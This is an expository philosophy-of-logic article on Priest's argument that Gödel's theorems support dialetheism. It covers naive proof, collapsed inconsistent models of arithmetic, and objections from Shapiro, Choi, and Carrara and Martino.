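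Priest agrees with Lucas that naive proof cannot be both recursive and consistent. But to infer that it is not recursive, one must assume that it is consistent, and Priest says this begs the question against him. Arguments for consistency usually rely on explosion, which he also rejects. He accepts, but does not defend, a materialist theory of mind, on which an electro-mechanical device could in theory reproduce the circuits of the brain. A machine could then list the naive theorems, so by Lucas's own reasoning they are inconsistent. Priest concedes in a footnote that this argument covers only what one person can prove, whereas naive proof is a social practice. He leaves open how the two are connected.

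The charge of begging the question does not settle which of two seemingly incompatible claims to give up. Some readers will be more confident that arithmetic is consistent than that people learn proof from a set of axioms, and they can reasonably deny that naive proof is recursive. Priest answers that they need an independent argument for consistency, which would have to refute dialetheism as a whole. One can also keep both claims, because they conflict only if the Gödel sentence of naive proof has a naive proof. A mind could be mechanical, consistent and incomplete. Qiuen Yu defended this combination against both Lucas and Priest in 1992, and answered Priest's reply in *Further explanations of the Gödel scenario of the mind* (1993).

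### Standards of proof that change

Mathematicians sometimes adopt new axioms. Gödel suggested in 1947 that they might accept an axiom because it implies many things they know to be true and nothing they know to be false. If no rule governs such additions, there may be no machine that could list everything mathematicians will ever prove. Priest avoids this difficulty by considering only current standards.

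But perhaps formulating a system changes the standards. On this view, mathematicians who write down their present methods as T and then prove φ have gone beyond T, and step 3 fails. Priest points out that they cannot simply have added φ as an axiom, because they prove φ. Dummett better explains how they go beyond T. He argues that once mathematicians have formulated a system, they can use it to define new properties, such as being a true statement of the system, and apply mathematical induction to them. The principle of induction is the same as before, but it now covers more properties.

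Priest replies that these properties are not new. The proof relation of the old system is recursive, so the language of arithmetic can already express it. "True statement of the system" means "true and a formula of the system", and arithmetic can already express "formula of the system". The notion of truth may be new once, but it would be new every time only if each language needed a truth predicate from a higher language, as in the hierarchy Alfred Tarski used to avoid the liar paradox. Priest rejects the hierarchy, so this reply depends on his treatment of the liar. A reader who accepts Tarski's solution can agree with Dummett that there is always a stronger system to move to.

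In 1987 Priest also argued that the proof relation would be recursive even if the standards changed in this way. He says the step from T to a stronger system follows a definite rule, so there are rules for generating rules of proof, and a machine could list all the resulting theorems. A theorem by William Craig then implies that those theorems can be derived from a recursive set of axioms.

Craig's proof supposes that a machine lists the theorems as α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on. It takes as axioms α₁, α₂ ∧ α₂, α₃ ∧ α₃ ∧ α₃ and so on, with n copies of the nth theorem. These axioms imply all the theorems. We can find out whether a given sentence is an axiom by counting the copies in it, running the machine until it has listed that many theorems, and comparing the repeated sentence with the last theorem listed.

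The argument works only if the changes follow a rule. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, considers what a person could eventually prove by reflecting on their own principles of proof, and says that we know very little about the nature of such reflection. Priest mentions a hierarchy of ever stronger theories that Solomon Feferman constructed in 1962, in which each theory proves the Gödel sentences of those below it. Such hierarchies stop being recursive only at levels far into the transfinite, and Priest doubts that they describe human thought at those levels. This shows that a machine could keep up with mathematicians who extended their methods in the way Feferman's hierarchy does, but it doesn't show that mathematicians extend them that way. By 2006 Priest accepts that changes in standards need not follow rules, and he relies only on the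 standards in operation "here and now".

Craig's theorem also doesn't show that T meets the 1987 argument's other requirement, that its axioms are intuitively correct. Nobody would find the fiftieth of Craig's axioms obvious, and people would accept it because they already had a proof of the fiftieth theorem. To prove that all the axioms are true, they would have to know that the rules for generating rules never lead to an unsound system.

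### A theory that nobody can prove sound

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Priest. In a 1951 lecture, which Carrara and Martino quote, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems, which concern the whole-number solutions of equations. He reasoned that nobody can consistently claim to see that all the axioms and rules of a system are correct and also believe that the system contains all of mathematics. Anyone who saw that they were correct would also see that they were consistent, which is mathematical knowledge that the system does not provide.

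Carrara and Martino restate the argument for an ideal mathematician who makes no errors and has unlimited time. Suppose that a machine lists some sentences that this mathematician can prove, and let P be the arithmetical formula true of exactly the sentences on the list, with G as its Gödel sentence. If the mathematician can prove that everything on the list is true, G has a naive proof. Classically, it follows that the list is incomplete, since G is not on it. If the mathematician cannot prove this, the list may contain everything that has a naive proof, and then G is true but absolutely unprovable. A dialetheist can also hold that the list is complete, that the mathematician can prove it sound, and that G is therefore both true and false. Carrara and Martino conclude that, for a dialetheist, at least one of these claims is true:

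- no arithmetical formula of this kind represents naive provability;
- some arithmetical sentence is absolutely unprovable;
- some arithmetical sentence is a dialetheia.

Even if Priest is right that naive proof is recursive, he also needs a proof that the formula is sound to reach his conclusion. But Carrara and Martino argue that a further proof that the formula covers every naive proof would make arithmetic trivial. A mechanical theory of mind shows at most that a suitable formula exists. For example, a complete description of a mathematician's brain might determine exactly what that person can prove without giving any reason to think that all of it is true.

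Priest would answer that the axioms of naive proof are intuitively correct and that its rules intuitively preserve truth. The usual soundness proof works if the axioms fall under a few general principles, like the induction principle of PA, and mathematicians can see that each principle is correct in general. It fails if they can recognise the axioms only one at a time. The comparison with numerals favours a few general principles, since a teacher could pass these on. But Priest also compares proof with grammar, and this comparison counts against him because speakers follow the grammatical rules of their language without being able to state most of them. If mathematicians follow some rules of proof in the same way, they cannot prove those rules sound.

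Carrara and Martino themselves doubt that any arithmetical sentence is absolutely unprovable. G is equivalent to the claim that every number has a certain property, which a machine can check one number at a time. They find it hard to imagine what could prevent an ideal mathematician from seeing, by reflecting on the checking procedure, that every number has the property. But the procedure might be as complicated as a brain, and every number might have the property for no general reason that a mathematician could discover.

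They favor the claim that no formula represents naive provability, because mathematical creativity does not seem to be fixed in advance. They think that even a dialetheist should reject arithmetical dialetheias, since a computation gives each basic arithmetical statement a single truth value and the values of all other sentences depend on these. Priest would not accept this, because he allows that even numerical equations may be both true and false.

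*Can Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem be a Ground for Dialetheism?* (2017) argues that the theorem shows only that a sufficiently strong arithmetic cannot be both complete and consistent. On this view, the Gödel sentence leads to a true contradiction only if one already assumes completeness or inconsistency. Priest assumes only that naive proof proves its own Gödel sentence, on the grounds that mathematicians can prove their own methods sound. He says he does not know whether naive proof decides every sentence.

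## Whether arithmetic can be inconsistent without proving everything

If naive proof is inconsistent, Priest has to explain why mathematicians cannot prove that 0 = 1. It is not enough that explosion fails in LP, because an inconsistent arithmetic might still prove 0 = 1 in some other way. In the 2006 edition he answers with models of arithmetic in which some contradictions are true but 0 = 1 is false and not also true.

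David Nelson constructed an inconsistent arithmetic in 1959, the first that Priest knows of. Current work goes back to Robert Meyer, who noticed in the 1970s that an arithmetic he was studying had inconsistent models with only two objects. Jean Paul Van Bendegem later used finite models to argue that there are only finitely many numbers, and so a greatest one. Priest interpreted that number as the least inconsistent number instead.

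### Collapsing the natural numbers

An LP model gives each predicate an extension, which contains the things it is true of, and an anti-extension, which contains the things it is false of. Everything belongs to at least one of them, and some things may belong to both.

To collapse a model of arithmetic, we sort its numbers into groups and treat each group as a single number. The sorting has to be a congruence, meaning that if we replace numbers with others from the same groups, their successors, sums and products stay in the same groups too. An atomic statement about groups is true if it is true for some choice of a member from each group, and false if it is false for some choice, so it can be both true and false.

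According to the Collapsing Lemma, every sentence true in the original model is also true in the collapsed one, and every false sentence is still false, though some may become both. For atomic sentences this follows from the definition. It extends to longer sentences because, in LP, giving the parts of a sentence an extra value never takes a value away from the whole. Similarly, if α is true of every number, it is true of every group, so "every number is α" remains true.

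In one such model, each number below 10 has a group to itself, and two numbers from 10 upwards share a group if they differ by a multiple of 6. One group contains 10, 16, 22 and so on, and the next contains 11, 17, 23 and so on. This makes sixteen groups, so counting goes from 0 to 15 and then back to 10.

- 10 = 16 is true because both numerals name the same group.
- 10 ≠ 16 is true because it is true in the standard model, and the collapse preserves it.

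Since the numerals name the same group, 10 ≠ 10 is true as well. But 9 = 9 is only true, and 9 = 15 and 0 = 1 are only false, because no choice of members makes the two sides equal. The theory of the model is the set of all sentences that are true in it, including those that are also false. It doesn't contain 0 = 1, so it is not trivial.

By the lemma, the theory contains every truth of the standard model, even those that seem to need more than sixteen objects. For example, it contains the statement that there is no greatest number, since 10 = 16 and so 10 is greater than 15. It also contains the statement that there are at least seventeen numbers, because any two of the numbers from 0 to 16 are different, even 10 and 16, which are also equal.

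The theory is also decidable. A machine can compute the values of equations from finite tables of successors, sums and products, and combine those values using the LP truth tables. It can evaluate "every number is α" by checking sixteen cases.

Priest remarks that if an arithmetic like this were correct, there would be an algorithm for solving any arithmetical problem. But its answers can be uninformative. For Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, the algorithm would answer "both true and false", which doesn't show whether the conjecture is true in the standard model. The conjecture is true in the inconsistent model because it holds for the numbers up to 15, and every object in the model is one of these. Its negation is also true there because 10 is different from every number, including itself, and so is different from every sum of two primes.

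### Its own Gödel sentence

Let Y be a complete, axiomatisable and inconsistent arithmetic that contains every truth of the standard model, such as the theory of the sixteen-object model. A machine can check proofs in Y, so an arithmetical formula β expresses provability in Y. If Y proves α, then β⟨α⟩ is true in the standard model, so Y proves β⟨α⟩. If Y does not prove α, then ¬β⟨α⟩ is true in the standard model, so Y proves ¬β⟨α⟩. Let γ be the sentence ¬β⟨γ⟩.

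1. Suppose that Y proves γ. Then it proves β⟨γ⟩, which is equivalent to ¬γ.
2. Suppose that Y does not prove γ. Then it proves ¬γ, because it is complete. It also proves ¬β⟨γ⟩, which is γ.
3. In either case Y proves both γ and ¬γ.

Y also proves every instance of reflection, β⟨α⟩ ⊃ α, which PA cannot do, by Löb's theorem. If Y proves α, the instance follows from α. If Y does not prove α, it proves ¬β⟨α⟩, and the instance follows from that.

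A classical logician can accept all of this as a description of Y. Since Y proves γ, some ordinary number codes a proof of γ, so γ is false in the standard model. On the classical view, Y is non-trivial but proves some falsehoods.

Y can even prove that it is not trivial, because it proves ¬β⟨0 = 1⟩. Priest warns that it may also prove β⟨0 = 1⟩, and the theory of the sixteen-object model does. If we code sentences by powers of primes, as Gödel did, the code of every sentence is a multiple of 6 and greater than 10, so the model puts all these codes in one group. In the model, 0 = 1 then has the same code as 0 = 0, which is provable, so "0 = 1 is provable" is true as well as false. With the reflection instance β⟨0 = 1⟩ ⊃ 0 = 1, modus ponens would give 0 = 1, but LP has no modus ponens for ⊃.

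### Possible and true

Models like this show that an arithmetic can contain contradictions without containing every sentence, but not that the contradictions are true of the numbers. Priest agrees that the theory of any model is true of that model, and says the question is which model is the correct interpretation of the language of arithmetic.

Priest points out that the dispute is unusual because the defender of an inconsistent arithmetic accepts everything the defender of the standard one accepts. They disagree only about the additional sentences, and Priest thinks that rejecting these because they are inconsistent begs the question. But someone who accepts standard arithmetic still needs a reason to add 10 ≠ 10. Priest mentions the advantages of a complete and decidable theory, but concedes that these advantages do not prove the theory true.

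Seungrak Choi argues in *Can Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem be a Ground for Dialetheism?* that Priest's argument is circular, pointing out that the Gödel sentence has the value "both" only in inconsistent models. The charge is correct for the derivation in Y, which starts from an inconsistent and complete theory. But Priest uses Y only to show that his conclusion is technically feasible, and relies on the argument about naive proof to show that it is true.

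### Arithmetic without modus ponens

Naive proof uses modus ponens constantly, so a theory without it is a poor model of naive proof. One remedy is to add a separate conditional that obeys the rule. PA still has finite inconsistent models in some logics of this kind.

Priest defends giving up modus ponens in an essay for Inference (2021). He compares Löb's theorem with Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence such as "If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" to prove that 0 = 1. The two proofs have the same structure, and both depend on modus ponens and contraction, the step from A → (A → B) to A → B. Priest wants an arithmetic that proves all instances of reflection, so he must give up one of these rules to block Löb's proof. He suspects that many standard results would be lost without contraction, whereas the inconsistent arithmetics keep all the standard truths without modus ponens.

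A letter to the editors of Inference objects that the proof of the Collapsing Lemma uses modus ponens, so Priest would be relying on the rule to show that mathematicians don't need it. In the 2006 edition he suggests collapsing a model of set theory as well, so that the theorems of ordinary set theory, including those about models, remain true in the collapsed version. This would make the lemma true by Priest's own standards, but its usual proof would still be invalid.

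The letter also observes that "provable" has an unusual sense here, since an arithmetic without modus ponens lacks the chains of deduction that mathematicians ordinarily use. This matters more for Priest's argument, which is about those chains. One can check whether a sentence belongs to the theory of the sixteen-object model by evaluating it in the tables, without deducing it from anything.

### Shapiro's PA* and the number that is and is not a code

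Shapiro's *Incompleteness and Inconsistency* (2002) presents a formal theory, PA*, which combines PA with Priest's semantics. PA* proves its own Gödel sentence and its own soundness. It is inconsistent but presumably does not prove every sentence.

Shapiro then considers what a dialetheist who accepts this system must believe. Let γ be its Gödel sentence, and let g be the code of a proof of γ. A mechanical check confirms that g codes this proof, so the system proves Prf(g, ⟨γ⟩). But γ is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of γ, so the system also proves ¬Prf(g, ⟨γ⟩). The contradiction concerns a primitive recursive relation, one that a machine can decide by a computation whose length it can bound in advance. If the system is sound, even this elementary part of mathematics is inconsistent.

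Shapiro considers three responses and argues against all of them:

- The dialetheist can deny that the system is sound, because primitive recursive relations are consistent.
- The dialetheist can accept that it is sound but deny that statements about Prf match facts about proofs. This gives up the idea that numbers and strings of symbols have the same structure.
- The dialetheist can accept that it is sound and that the match holds. Then g both is and is not the code of a proof of γ, and γ is both provable and not provable.

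Priest discusses the objection in terms of Y, which has the same features. Since he wants to take seriously the idea that Y is the true arithmetic, he cannot deny that Y is sound. He thinks giving up the match would be a loss, though a smaller loss than Shapiro believes. He prefers to accept that facts about provability can be contradictory.

Shapiro objects that PA would then be inconsistent too. PA represents every recursive relation, so if g both is and is not the code of the proof, PA proves both that it is and that it is not. Since PA uses classical logic, it would also prove everything else.

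Priest replies that if Y describes the recursive relations correctly, PA does not represent all of them. He uses the successor relation in the sixteen-object model to show where the usual proof of representability fails. The proof has to show that whenever i is the successor of j, PA proves that it is. When j is 9, the proof takes a number k whose successor is i and infers from k + 1 = 9 + 1 that k = 9. In the model, k could be 15, because 15 + 1 = 10, but 15 = 9 is only false. PA is then incomplete, since it does not prove 16 = 10, but it is not inconsistent.

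This reply is hard to reconcile with Priest's advice to take the facts about provability from the arithmetic. In the sixteen-object model, "PA proves 0 = 1" is true because 0 = 1 has the same code as a theorem of PA. "The theory of this model proves 0 = 1" is true for the same reason, so a dialetheist who thinks the theory is sound would have to explain why 0 = 1 is not true.

Priest does not propose this model as the true arithmetic. He suggests that the inconsistencies might begin only with numbers too large to mean anything to human beings. Any finite model, however, has only finitely many codes for infinitely many sentences. A larger model may give different codes to the sentences people actually use, but sentences that are long enough will still share codes.

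### Checking an equation and its negation

Shapiro also asks how anyone could verify, by almost the same procedure, that g is the code of a proof of γ and that it is not. Priest answers that in LP, verifying a sentence and verifying its negation are separate tasks. To find out whether 10 = 10 is true, we look in the extension of identity, and to find out whether 10 ≠ 10 is true, we look in its anti-extension. Suppose the code of the proof is 37. Then g is the code because g = 37, and it is also not the code if g ≠ 37, which is true if 37 ≠ 37. "γ is not provable" means that every number is different from the code, which is compatible with γ having a proof.

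Priest adds that the ink marks that represent a proof need not be inconsistent, even if the abstract proof is. This explains why nobody would see a page that both is and is not a proof.

The answer gives truth conditions but no way to check whether they hold. In the sixteen-object model, we know that 10 ≠ 10 because 10 and 16 were different numbers before the collapse. Someone checking a proof with code 37 has no earlier model to consult, and Priest describes no calculation that would show that 37 ≠ 37.

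Carrara and Martino hold that computation rules out arithmetical dialetheias altogether. They put their point in terms of rejection, an attitude that Priest introduced because a dialetheist cannot always exclude a sentence by asserting its negation. Nobody can both accept and reject the same sentence. They conclude that if Priest's argument succeeded, dialetheists would face a paradox of their own, because they would have to accept an arithmetical dialetheia that they also have reason to reject. Priest can reply that a computation that returns "true" for 10 = 10 does not settle whether 10 ≠ 10 is true as well, but he needs some reason to think that it could be.

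In 2022 Choi argued that no primitive recursive relation can be inconsistent. Priest relies on a model in which identity is inconsistent, but the existence of such a model does not guarantee that its identity relation is primitive recursive. Choi also objects that Priest's identity relation combines ordinary identity with a congruence. In the sixteen-object model, the congruence makes 10 = 16 true and ordinary identity makes 10 ≠ 16 true.

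The usual definition of a primitive recursive relation supports Choi. It requires a function that returns one value if the relation holds and another if it does not, and a function cannot return both for the same input. Choi concludes that Priest needs new definitions. Priest could accept this, because he already expects the theory of computation to change along with arithmetic, but then he could not assume that ordinary results about recursive relations still hold.

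### A Curry argument for deducibility

In 2019 Shapiro corrected some errors in his earlier paper and added a Curry version of the Gödel argument. He tentatively concluded that even a dialetheist will not easily find an arithmetic that is both interesting and complete. The discussion also raised the question of whether inconsistent arithmetics prove a sentence that asserts its own provability. Priest describes this question as open in his essay in Inference. PA proves its own version of the sentence by Löb's theorem. In the sixteen-object model such a sentence is true, but only because every sentence there has the code of a theorem.

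Carrara and Martino give a Curry-style argument about naive proof itself. Let R be an arithmetical formula such that R(⟨A⟩, ⟨B⟩) is true if and only if there is a naive deduction of B from A. Suppose that a machine could list the pairs that satisfy R, and that a mathematician can prove that R is correct. For any sentence C, diagonalisation gives a sentence H of the form R(⟨H⟩, ⟨C⟩), so H is true if and only if there is a naive deduction of C from H.

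1. Assume H.
2. Then C is deducible from H.
3. Deductions preserve truth and H is true by assumption, so C is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a deduction of C from H, so R(⟨H⟩, ⟨C⟩) is true without any assumption.
5. This is H, so H is true.
6. C is deducible from H, and H is true, so C is true.

Since C can be any sentence, including 0 = 1, arithmetic is trivial. The argument uses neither negation nor explosion, so a paraconsistent logic does not block it.

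Some logicians avoid conclusions like this with a substructural logic, which restricts the general rules for combining premises. Step 3 uses the assumption H twice, first to establish that C is deducible from H and then as the premise of that deduction. Step 4 counts these two uses as one, which requires structural contraction. Some substructural logics restrict contraction, and others restrict the rule for chaining deductions. Carrara and Martino doubt that such restrictions are appropriate here, because logicians devised them for self-referential sentences and H is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. They conclude instead that no formula can be proved to capture naive deducibility.

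Priest's case for giving up modus ponens suggests another reply. If the principle that deductions preserve truth is only a material conditional, the mathematician gets ¬H ∨ C at step 3 and cannot combine this with H to infer C. This is a serious drawback, because a mathematician who has established H and knows that C is deducible from it would normally infer C.

Carrara and Martino think that Priest's own argument does not lead to triviality, because it requires a mathematician to know only that β is sound, not that it covers every naive proof. Step 4 of the Curry argument seems to require knowing that R covers every deduction. But if R does cover every deduction, it is true of H and C as soon as someone has deduced C from H, and a search through the list will eventually confirm this. Carrara and Martino allow Priest the same kind of search to confirm that γ is provable. So if knowing that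 β is sound is enough for Priest's argument, knowing that R is sound is enough for the Curry argument.

Priest's argument might survive for a better reason. His derivation of γ needs reflection only as a material conditional, since it gets from β⟨γ⟩ ⊃ γ to ¬β⟨γ⟩ without modus ponens. Step 3 of the Curry argument needs a stronger principle that allows the mathematician to infer C. If mathematicians can prove soundness only in the material form, Priest could accept the contradiction and avoid triviality. But his soundness proof uses a conditional that obeys modus ponens, and the same induction would show that deductions preserve truth in the stronger sense. He would then have to give up structural contraction and show that his derivation of the contradiction still works without it.
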